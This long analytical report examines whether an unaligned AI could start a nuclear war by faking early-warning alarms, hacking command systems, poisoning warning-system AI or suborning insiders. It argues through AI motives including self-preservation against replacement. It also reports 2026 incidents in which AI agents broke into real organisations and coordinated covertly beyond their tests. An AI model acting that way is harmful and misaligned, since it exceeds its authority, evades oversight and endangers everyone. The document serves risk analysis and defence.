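| One alarm, while the other sensor works but sees nothing | 0.005% | 32% |
| Two alarms, sensors fail independently | 47% | 99.99% |
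| Two alarms, manipulator triggers both once in 10,000 | 0.9% | 98.9% |
| Two alarms, manipulator triggers both once in 100 | 0.009% | 48% |

A crisis raises the odds that an alarm is real more than confirmation from a second sensor does. With these numbers, a second independent alarm multiplies the odds of a real attack by 950, while moving from an ordinary day to a crisis multiplies them by about 10,000. On an ordinary day, officers could safely dismiss an alarm that the other sensor contradicts, but in a crisis there would still be a 32 per cent chance of a real attack.

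Two alarms in a crisis are very likely to be real whether or not the one-in-10,000 manipulator exists, but the manipulator raises the chance that they are false from about one in 9,000 to about one in 90.

The table's last row covers a manipulator that acts only in crises. If it could stage a double alarm in one crisis occasion out of 100, officers who saw such an alarm should put the chance of a real attack at slightly under half. Officers who overlooked this possibility would still be 99.99 per cent confident that the attack was real.

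### What a deceiver would do differently

A deceiver could adapt a false warning to the checks that have caught accidental ones. The false warning of June 1980 was recognisable because the twos on the screens were random and differed from one screen to the next. A deceiver would show a believable attack, much like the scenario that leaked into the live system in 1979, which specialists had designed to look real. That scenario appeared at three command posts at once, but their agreement was very weak evidence of an attack because the data came from the same computers at NORAD. Petrov's main clue was that five missiles were too few for a real attack, and this is now so well known that a deceiver would be unlikely to show so few.

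Some of the repairs made after 1980 are also better suited to catching accidents than deception. NORAD added a code that reveals when a message has changed in transmission. Such a code catches random errors, but someone forging a whole message could work out the matching code too, unless it depended on a secret key. Another repair was more useful against deception. SAC's duty officers had previously alerted the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, in most conditions, they had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors.

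Satellites and radars exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, so a deceiver would need to fake matching data from both or convince officers that a sensor showing no attack was broken. Telephoning a radar site to check helps only if the person who answers is genuine, and voice-cloning AI makes that less certain. A deliberate false warning that fooled only the central computers would probably fail on an ordinary day, as the accidental ones did, but during a crisis officers would be more willing to explain away sensor data that contradicted it.

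A deceiver might also benefit from a false warning that didn't convince a president. SAC started its bombers' engines even when it knew the data was ambiguous, because the aircraft had so little time to escape. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers could see such an alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed American official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. A false warning in one country could cause real military activity, which the other country's sensors would correctly detect.

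### The cost of doubting alarms

Officers who learn to doubt alarms will also doubt a real attack. In the Bayesian example, a single sensor misses 5 per cent of attacks, and requiring both sensors to agree raises that to nearly 10 per cent. If officers allow for a manipulator that triggers both sensors once in 100 crisis occasions, they will judge a double alarm more likely false than real, even when the attack is genuine.

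In 1980, Brown told Carter that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not cause "a real alarm to be ignored". That year, Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts even after officers decided the data was false, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. A state planning a surprise attack might therefore stage false alarms first, to exhaust the crews and teach them to ignore the screens.

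How sure a president needs to be before launching on warning depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a president thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times worse than losing the missiles in their silos. Launching on warning would then make sense only if the chance of a real attack were above about 99 per cent. In the crisis example, two independent alarms put that chance at 99.99 per cent, but the small chance of a manipulator lowers it to 98.9 per cent, just below the threshold. If the president also expected to lose most of the country's other nuclear forces, waiting would be more dangerous and the threshold would fall, so the same staged warning could be enough.

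## Why might an unaligned AI want to start a nuclear war, or want to avoid one?

The idea of catalytic nuclear war is about as old as the intercontinental missile. Herman Kahn, then a strategist at RAND, listed it in 1960 among the main ways a nuclear war might begin, and Kobe (1962) devoted a journal article to it, *A theory of catalytic war*. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being changed itself. Detailed public discussion was rare. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had been more explicit in print than analysts about how an accidental war might start.

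At the time, a small or new nuclear power seemed the most likely culprit. It might hope that two stronger rivals would destroy each other, or it might want to draw a powerful ally into a war it was losing.

It never happened, probably for several reasons. A small state would have had to pass off its own bomb as a superpower's, and a single explosion looks little like the mass attack that warning crews expected. A superpower that discovered the trick would have had strong reason to destroy the culprit. Even an undetected culprit would have suffered from the fallout and the collapse of world trade. Washington and Moscow also made the trick harder by setting up a hotline in 1963 and agreeing in 1971 to tell each other at once about any unexplained nuclear incident. Their missile submarines let them wait for an answer.

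The closest real case is probably South Africa, which secretly built six bombs. It planned to reveal them in a crisis so that Western governments would step in to help. It hoped to gain from other countries' fear of a nuclear war and did not want to start one.

### A catalyst without a bomb

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, has revived the theory and applied it to cyberattacks and AI. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, he argues that a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon, because it could interfere with warning systems or the information that leaders rely on. He begins with a false news story from 2016, which claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too.

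Johnson thinks an attack on early-warning satellites and radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, but he expects AI to make such attacks easier. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of his book *AI and the Bomb*, points out that, on his view, governments would have to worry about everyone with offensive AI, in addition to their Cold War worry about how many states had nuclear weapons.

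His most original idea is the "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the third party attacks both states and convinces each that the other is responsible. This is more dangerous than deceiving one state, because each government's precautions would look to the other like preparations for war.

A double-sided attack also has a weakness that Johnson does not discuss. Each government knows that it did not attack the other, so if both have suffered similar intrusions and their leaders talk, they have a strong clue that a third party is involved. The attacker therefore has to stop them from talking or keep either from believing the other's denials, which is easier in a crisis. Johnson does not estimate how likely any of this is. He relies mostly on invented scenarios of deception and on real incidents in which no one fired a shot, so his work is better evidence that such an attack is possible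 than that anyone could make it succeed.

In Johnson's scenarios, people use AI as a tool. An unaligned AI could itself be the third party that provokes the war, and much of what restrained states from doing this during the Cold War would not apply to it. It would have no capital city to lose in retaliation and no population to feed. It is less obvious that it would have any reason to start a war.

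### Five possible motives

An AI wants a war, in the sense used here, if it chooses actions because they make war more likely, whether or not it has feelings. There is no public evidence of an AI system planning a nuclear war. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. With one exception, the motives below therefore apply only to systems more capable than today's.

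The most familiar motive for starting a nuclear war is to get rid of the people who could switch the AI off. War would be a poor way to do this, because those people include engineers, data-centre staff and officials in many places, and the warheads would fall wherever military planners had aimed them. The warheads would also hit things the AI needs. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, about 50 kilometres from the White House. Survivors might well cut network connections and put the remaining computers under guard. An AI able to deceive two governments could probably copy itself to computers its developers did not control, which would protect it better and at far less risk.

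Distraction is a more plausible motive. An AI trying to seize power might want governments to be watching each other while it acted. But a crisis would distract them almost as well as a war, without destroying anything. A crisis could also help the AI if frightened governments hurried to give AI systems more authority. It could backfire, though, because governments in a crisis guard their networks more closely. The main danger is that the AI would start a crisis it could not control, leading to a war that nobody involved, including the AI, had chosen.

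An AI might also use the threat of war as blackmail. Hudson Institute's *Some problems in the near future* explains that an aggressor may need only to issue an ultimatum, because the victim must then choose between giving in and fighting, and a competent aggressor can make fighting look worse. This could work for an AI that really controlled nuclear weapons. An AI that could only fake an attack would largely undermine its own threat, because announcing that it could produce false warnings would give crews reason to doubt even an alarm from both kinds of sensor, as in the Bayesian example, and would give the two governments good reason to talk to each other.

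A desperate AI could start a nuclear war even if it didn't expect the war to go well. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI has a 30 per cent chance of achieving its goals if it stays quiet and a 2 per cent chance if it starts a war. It will stay quiet. Now suppose its developers are about to replace it with a system that has different goals, so that staying quiet offers only a 0.1 per cent chance. Starting a war still offers only a 2 per cent chance, but that is 20 times the chance it has if it stays quiet.

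A desperate AI would still compare war with other gambles, such as escaping, bargaining with its developers or trying to influence its successor's training. Secretly preparing a convincing false warning could take months or years, so an AI that learned it would be replaced within days would be unlikely to have time. This motive is therefore most worrying in an AI that has already prepared the means, perhaps as insurance, and has little to lose by using them.

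Finally, an AI might cause a nuclear war without intending to. It might break into a military network to obtain computing power, steal information or complete a task its operators had described badly. The country that found the intruder would not know its purpose. Johnson warns that a state unable to work out an attacker's intentions during a crisis may conclude that the attack was meant to disable its nuclear deterrent. If that state thought a first strike was coming, it might launch its own weapons first.

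The motives generally apply to more capable systems, but this route requires an AI that is capable enough to get into the wrong network and not capable or careful enough to foresee how a government would react. Axios notes that some recent AI agents have already acted maliciously on their own. A much more capable AI would probably see the danger and avoid it, so the risk from this route could rise as AI improves and later fall.

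### Why an AI would usually lose by a war

The main objection to all the deliberate motives is that AI depends on things a large nuclear war would destroy. It needs electricity from power stations that require fuel and staff, and people to repair its machines. It also needs chips, and most of the advanced ones come from Taiwan, which a war between the United States and China would put in great danger. Three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, considered a pandemic that killed most of humanity and concluded that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A nuclear war that killed as many people would also destroy equipment.

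Even computers far from any explosion would not last. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody could make new ones, about 35 per cent would still work after ten years and 12 per cent after 20. Most would probably lose power much sooner, since data centres typically store only a few days' fuel for their emergency generators.

An unaligned AI could get much of what it wants in peacetime. Companies and governments are already giving AI systems more work and more access, and an AI that behaved well could gain influence with little risk. Even one that meant to get rid of people eventually would have reason to wait until machines could replace them. Such an AI might work to prevent a nuclear war between humans because it would have so much to lose. It could still be dangerous, because if it secretly disabled one country's missiles to protect itself, that country might detect the interference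 and take it for the start of a disarming strike.

The objection is strong if the AI is far-sighted, depends on today's economy and faces the prospect of a general war. It is weaker if any of these conditions doesn't hold.

A regional war might leave most of the AI's resources intact. India and Pakistan make few of the world's advanced chips, so a nuclear war between them would do much less direct damage to AI than one between the United States and China. Smoke from burning cities could still harm harvests and economies worldwide. An AI looking for a distraction might accept that harm, but it could not be sure that other nuclear powers would stay out.

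Keeping copies on several continents would make it more likely that some part of the AI survived. This would protect it better against bombs than against shortages, because copies in Brazil and Australia would still need replacement chips from the same few factories. Robotic industry would make a larger difference. If robots could run power stations, mines and chip factories without people, the AI would lose much of its reason to keep people alive, though it would still have to protect the factories. No such economy exists, so this part of the objection holds for now, but progress in robotics will gradually weaken it.

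Some goals do not require the AI to survive. A person who wanted a war could train or instruct an AI to cause one, and the AI would have succeeded once the missiles flew. An AI's only goal might also be to finish its current task, whatever happens afterwards. Even an AI that needs to survive might be wrong about how much it depends on people.

### Could an AI-caused nuclear war kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked whether an AI could kill every human being, without trying to predict whether it would attack. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They worked out what an AI would have to do to leave no survivors through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer explains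 the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American).

They considered three ways in which AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could build AI into its own launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, either with persuasive messages about an enemy or with false technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons, most likely through computer networks.

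None of these led to extinction, even when the team assumed that an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if the AI chose the targets that would burn most fiercely, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects that such a war would be cataclysmic but that some people would survive and might rebuild.

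The other two scenarios worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, and the team could not rule out that an AI would then hunt down isolated survivors. A few hundred million tonnes of especially powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The researchers treated this as a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI would bring it about. They concluded that causing extinction would be immensely hard but not impossible, and that it would not happen by accident.

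An attacker might still use nuclear weapons in combination with other methods. The researchers noted that a disease would not have to be as deadly if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the places where people survived. They also warned that a much smaller and poorer population might not survive the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a superintelligent AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND's researchers had thought of. Its main argument was that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

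One commenter objected that this changed the question, which RAND had deliberately limited to extinction. Another asked for a concrete example of how an AI would do it. The Observatory is right that loss of control could lead to extinction, so a study of direct killing cannot settle the whole question. But its historical example, the bombing of Rotterdam, is a poor parallel for a false nuclear warning. By the time of the bombing, German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and the Dutch knew to whom they were surrendering. An AI that tricked two countries into destroying each other would have no army on the ground, and the countries might not even know it existed. Rotterdam is a better parallel for an AI that openly controls weapons and issues demands.

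*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* still rejects RAND's earlier conclusion about extinction, but reports that RAND researchers hypothesised in a later paper that people could devise practical safeguards against a superintelligent AI.

Extinction is too high a threshold for anyone guarding a warning system. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would leave about four billion people alive, so RAND's researchers would have counted it as a failure to cause extinction. Such a war would also be much easier to bring about. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, and starting a war with a false warning requires much less in all four respects.

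| What the AI needs | To cause extinction | To start a nuclear war with a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Must aim at extinction | Must aim at a war or a crisis |
| Control of physical systems | Must control weapons, factories or other means of killing | None over weapons, because people fire them |
| Deception | Must win people's help and hide its actions until it succeeds | Must hide its preparations, then convince a few people for several minutes |
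| Survival without people | Must keep operating in order to kill the last survivors | Not needed once the missiles are in flight |

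## Could an AI break into the computers behind warning and command?

An intruder in the computers of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could show warning crews a false attack, blind a sensor, cut a communication link, or send launch crews a forged order. Only the forged order would bypass the president. The other three could start a war only by changing what leaders believe or fear.

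Blinding a sensor or cutting a link is usually easier than faking an attack or forging an order, because almost any fault will do. An intruder can crash a computer without understanding what it calculates. To fake an attack, the intruder must know how the system represents missiles and must keep other sources from contradicting the false data. Forging an order requires secret codes.

| Effect | What the attacker needs | Main safeguards | How it could lead to war |
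|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded sensor | A fault in one system | Overlapping coverage, spare systems | Looks like the start of an attack, or removes evidence against a false alarm |
| Cut link | Faults in several links at once | Many separate channels | Leaders fear losing the ability to retaliate and cannot telephone to check |
| False attack picture | Believable data in every source that crews compare | Two kinds of sensor, direct sensor data, crews' judgement | The president gives a genuine launch order |
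| Forged order | Genuine codes and a way to send them | Sealed codes, several crews | Crews fire without the president |

Disabling a warning sensor is more dangerous when combined with a false picture. An intruder who disabled American satellites would leave American officers, like Russian ones, unable to treat the lack of a satellite warning as good evidence that nobody has fired. That alone could make a crisis much worse. The Congressional Research Service reports that US officials have described an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as highly escalatory.

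### Why a false picture needs less than a forged order

Launch crews reject an order unless its codes match exactly. If, for example, a code had eight characters, each a letter or a digit, there would be about 2.8 trillion possible codes, and an attacker who sent one every second would need about 89,000 years to try them all. A faster computer would not help much, because people read the messages and would report a stream of wrong ones. The attacker would have to get the real codes from the people or equipment that hold them.

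An enemy missile carries no code that proves it is real, so warning crews have to judge whether the data is plausible. If false data convinces the president to launch, the president will supply the genuine codes.

Encryption also protects orders better than it protects warnings. A radar station can use a secret key to mark its reports so that the command centre detects any forgery or alteration in transit. But an intruder who controls the computer that prepares the reports doesn't need to steal the key, because that computer will mark false reports as genuine. A separate channel protects better, such as the direct sensor data that Strategic Air Command's officers had to consult after the false alarms of 1980. The intruder would then have to corrupt both channels consistently.

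Much of NC3 is difficult to break into because it is behind an air gap, meaning it is physically separated from the internet and other outside networks. Data still has to cross the gap for repairs and new software. In 2008 an infected flash drive compromised classified US military networks. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, also crossed an air gap, probably on a USB drive. It played recordings of normal readings to the plant's monitoring systems while the machines were failing. This is the closest known precedent for planting false data inside an isolated network, although it hid a real event rather than inventing one. Its makers needed years of work and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment.

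An air gap would also hamper an AI because an old warning network lacks the powerful computers that large AI models need. The AI could not run inside the network and adapt to what it found, so it would have to write a smaller program in advance, and that program would have to work without further instructions.

Old and unusual hardware also gives some protection. Until 2019, one US nuclear command system stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, officials at the agency that maintains US warheads said the warheads contain little information technology at risk because of their age. But engineers rarely rewrite old software, so an attacker who finds a flaw may be able to use it for decades. Unfamiliar machinery is also a weaker obstacle to an AI that can learn an obsolete programming language from a manual, though it would still need the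 manual and something to practise on.

### What public audits have found

Little is publicly known about NC3's weaknesses, and nearly all of it concerns the United States. The most direct finding comes from *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary. The board found that the military regularly checked whether its nuclear forces were reliable and ready, but that nobody had assessed most of the systems from end to end against the most capable cyberattackers. A 2007 Air Force study had covered only part of the problem for land-based missiles.

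The board sorted attackers into six tiers. The lowest two use known flaws, the middle two find new ones, and the top two can spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The board's example was a Soviet operation that began in the late 1970s and bugged 16 IBM typewriters in American diplomatic buildings, transmitting every keystroke. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service told it.

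The board concluded that nobody could fully defend against the top two tiers, but it expected nuclear deterrence to remain viable. Only a few countries had such skills, those countries had much to lose, and the United States could probably identify who was behind an attack that threatened its existence. This reasoning would be weaker for an unaligned AI, which would have no territory to lose and might want the victim to blame someone else. The board's confidence about identifying attackers applied to very large or long campaigns, which leave many clues. It accepted that tracing an isolated attack "can be slow and difficult". A false warning needs to fool a government for only a few minutes, which may be too little time to trace its source.

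The board worried most that American weapons would fail when a president ordered their use, so its main nuclear recommendation was to keep command links and weapons available during a cyberattack. That would help against blinded sensors and cut links. It would help less against a false warning of attack, because the danger there is that a president would launch working weapons in response.

Tests of other weapons show what a moderately skilled attacker could do. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed Department of Defense tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly every major weapon under development had flaws that could cause its mission to fail. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Another made messages appear that told users to insert two quarters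 to continue. Another took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens and manipulate the system.

The defenders often didn't notice the attacks, which would let a real attacker keep trying. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to spot. In one test the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In another, the testers rebooted the system and the operators suspected nothing because it crashed so often.

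These results give little direct evidence about NC3. GAO did not name the weapons, and their makers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. One system kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access. But the tests were easier to withstand than a real campaign. Most lasted days or weeks, one team had only 41 hours, and some teams could not attack through contractors' or classified networks. Fixes were also slow. One programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the next team used the same flaws to take control.

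Two policy studies from 2018 considered nuclear weapons specifically. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, included among its main concerns spoofing, which means feeding a sensor, network or person a false signal that looks genuine. The paper warned that successful spoofing could hijack a decision to launch, according to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons cyber attack risk relatively high says report*. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) drew on a group of former officials and military leaders convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. It called for changes to US nuclear policy and posture and for talks with Russia, according to NTI's *New report finds nuclear weapons and related systems increasingly vulnerable cyberattack*. Both studies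 make a good case that the danger exists, but neither can show from public evidence how likely an attack is to succeed.

### What modernisation has changed

Oversight has improved since 2013. US law now requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. Congress also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of whether cyberattacks and other failures could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons. The review covered the early-warning system. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced its *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), to judge whether the department's work on high-risk NC3 systems is effective.

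Progress in securing the weapons themselves looks slower. GAO says in its current summary that efforts to identify and reduce cyber risks to particular nuclear weapons and the equipment that makes them are still at an early stage. It also found that the warhead agency had little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information, because oversight of them was weak. An attacker could use such information to learn how a system works before trying to break into it. But the warhead agency does not run the warning network, so these findings bear only indirectly on the risk of a false warning.

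The systems that need protection are changing. The United States expects to spend $154 billion running and modernising NC3 between 2025 and 2034. Officials want to use more commercial technology and have discussed connecting nuclear command more closely with conventional command. Engineers can build security into a new system from the start, which GAO found easier and cheaper than adding it later. But more software and connections give an attacker more entry points. The new warheads due after 2030 may contain more information technology than today's. Another Defense Science Board group advised against making new nuclear weapons "networked by default", Federal News Network reported.

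Russia, China, India and Pakistan publish no comparable audits, so outsiders know even less about the weaknesses of their systems.

### What AI attackers could do by autumn 2026

Unal (2018), in *Cyber Armageddon*, wrote that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would need "extraordinary state-level capabilities" and virtual or physical access to closed networks. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, expected that AI might one day find software flaws unknown to defenders. By 2026, AI systems could supply much of the skill that once required a state, but they were much less able to provide access to closed networks.

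The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, from finding a way in to gaining full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

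The practice network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, and stopped the attack when they did, an intruder would get through all 32 steps only about 19 per cent of the time. With the 30 per cent completion rate, the chance of success would fall to about 6 per cent. A nuclear network would also have an air gap and unfamiliar equipment, and there might be no route to the goal at all. But the assumed 5 per cent chance of detection may be too high, because the human defenders in GAO's tests often noticed a far smaller share of what the testers did.

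On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber ability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, a model reached that level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, seven months earlier.

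The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and there is no public evidence that anyone has tested Astra against a nuclear command network. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gives only a small group access to the model's full abilities. These limits make it harder for people to misuse the model, but they would help less if the model itself were unaligned and ran inside the company without them.

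The UK institute also tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs it completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target later installs. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that nobody had asked Astra to do this and that the targets were outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed such attacks in 6.3 per cent of runs. A supply-chain attack is one of the few attacks that could cross an air gap, because the defenders carry the tampered software across it themselves. But a nuclear network takes its software from a few vetted suppliers, and its engineers may test a change for months before installing it.

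From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

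Hugging Face connects to the internet and accepts files from the public, so it was much easier to reach than a warning network. But an attack on a warning network could be similar in scale and as hard to attribute. GAO's testers worked in small teams for short periods, whereas hundreds of agents could probe a supplier around the clock. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A government whose sensors failed during a crisis might have only minutes to judge who was responsible, and it might well blame its rival.

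On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July). One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of programming code, and it ran on 15 systems. Nuclear operators do not install software straight from such libraries, but GAO found that many weapon systems contain commercial and open-source software. A flaw could therefore enter a contractor's product long before it reached a secure network. The incidents also support the idea that an AI could enter the wrong network without aiming to start a war.

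The 2026 evidence shows that AI systems can break into ordinary company networks, even without instructions, but not that they can cross an air gap, understand a secret warning system and produce matching false data from satellites and radars at the right moment. A state's intelligence service might provide the missing access, or an AI might look for an insider who could. Of the four effects, a temporary failure in a sensor or link is the most plausible result of a break-in by today's AI, and a forged launch order is the least plausible. A false picture on one part of the network falls between the two in plausibility, and would be most dangerous if the sensor that could disprove it failed at the same time. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them.

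### How AI inside a warning system adds targets

Armed forces are also putting AI into the systems that attackers might target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who noted that parts of NC3 already use AI. One use they discussed was combining data from early-warning sensors, which they thought could make accidental errors more likely. Using AI this way would also give an attacker new ways to cause errors on purpose.

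Ordinary software follows rules that programmers write, and other programmers can inspect them. A machine-learning system instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers until it gives the right answers to a large set of examples, and nobody can simply read those numbers to see what the system will do. An attacker can exploit this in three ways.

Someone could poison a warning system's training data, for example by adding examples that label harmless rocket launches as attacks, and the system might then raise false alarms about similar launches. Early-warning systems are especially vulnerable because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train them on simulated attacks. Whoever makes or alters the simulations therefore helps to decide what the system will recognise as an attack.

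A hidden trigger is harder to find. The system behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. If there were a million possible patterns and testers tried 10,000 of them at random, they would have a 1 per cent chance of finding the trigger. The system could therefore pass its tests and work well for years, and its good record would make crews trust it more.

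An attacker can mislead the software without changing it, by making small alterations to an image or signal that cause the software to misjudge it, although a person might see nothing odd. In principle, someone who can influence what a sensor observes could do this without breaking into a computer. Johnson warned in 2022 that attackers could use AI to generate realistic false data for this purpose. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced models.

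None of these attacks is certain to work. An attacker who doesn't know the system's design or training data has to guess, and small changes may disappear in the noise of a real sensor. Crews can also check the software's conclusion against the original satellite and radar data, unless the software shows them only a single combined result.

The Federation recommends testing AI in nuclear systems specifically against deliberate manipulation, and running it on isolated computers where necessary. Isolation would make a finished system harder for an attacker to reach, but would not remove a trigger already inside it. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that older safety reviews assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately, assumptions that may not hold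 for AI.

US law deals more with launch orders than with the manipulation of warning systems. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards such as the way weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine and the human actions needed to carry it out. A warning system could be manipulated without affecting any of these.

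## Could an AI bribe, blackmail or deceive the people who judge a warning?

An AI that could not get into a warning network might instead recruit an insider, a person with authorised access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. It could also deceive the people who depend on the network. An insider usually knows he is breaking the rules, but deception works even on people who are trying to do their jobs well.

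### Buying or forcing help

To bribe someone, an AI would need money, a way to reach the person and a request the person might accept. Money would probably be the easiest of these to get, because past bribes have been small. Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, sold at least 92 sensitive military documents for about $42,000 before his arrest in 2024. The buyer had contacted him through a freelance work website, posing as a client who wanted geopolitical analysis.

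Some insiders want proof that a buyer they have never met is genuine. In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer, wrote to a foreign government offering to sell secrets about submarine reactors, and the letter reached the FBI. An agent posing as the buyer emailed him through an encrypted service and paid him in cryptocurrency, both of which an AI could do. But Toebbe also asked for reassurance, so the FBI had to arrange a signal at a building in Washington connected with the foreign country, which an AI without human helpers would find much harder.

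The main difficulty with bribery is that hardly anyone would take money to help start a nuclear war that might kill them and their family. The AI would have to hide its purpose, for example by posing as a foreign spy who wants documents. Bribery is therefore more useful for preparing a false warning than for influencing people during the few minutes they have to judge one.

Bribing someone in advance can work for a long time. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who handled communications for the submarine force, walked into the Soviet embassy in 1967 because he needed money. For 17 years, he and the relatives and friend he recruited sold the keys to American naval cipher machines. The Navy's security checks did not catch him, but his former wife reported him to the FBI.

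Even senior nuclear officers have secrets that a blackmailer could use. In October 2013, the US armed forces removed two such officers within days of each other. The deputy commander of STRATCOM lost his post over counterfeit casino chips, and the general in charge of the land-based missiles lost his over heavy drinking and contact with foreign women on an official trip to Moscow. Nobody is known to have blackmailed either man.

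Victims of blackmail can report it, and admitting an affair or a debt is much less bad than prison or a nuclear war. In a Department of Defense study of Americans caught spying since 1947, Katherine Herbig found that money was the most common motive and coercion was rare. An AI could threaten far more people than a human spy, but every threat would give someone a reason to call the security staff.

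### How well do the safeguards work?

The main American screening scheme for nuclear duty is the Personnel Reliability Program. Before people may handle nuclear weapons or the means of launching them, officials examine their health, finances and behaviour. Supervisors continue to monitor them and can suspend them at any time. Between 1975 and 1990 the armed forces removed roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the people in the programme each year. These removals show that supervisors act and that many unsuitable people pass the first check.

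Several cases show what screening can miss:

- In 1981 the Air Force arrested Christopher Cooke, a launch officer for Titan missiles, who had secretly contacted the Soviet embassy and passed it information.
- In 2014 investigators found that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to their proficiency tests. The Air Force implicated more than 90 of them, about half the launch officers on the base.
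- In 2015 and 2016 airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at a base in Wyoming used LSD off duty. The Air Force disciplined 14 people.

The Malmstrom case is the most worrying for anyone relying on colleagues to report each other. Dozens of screened officers took part in the cheating or knew about it, and investigators found it only because they were looking into drug use. The Wyoming group was discovered through one member's slip on social media. None of these people tried to cause a launch or a false warning, though, and none of the cases involved a warning crew.

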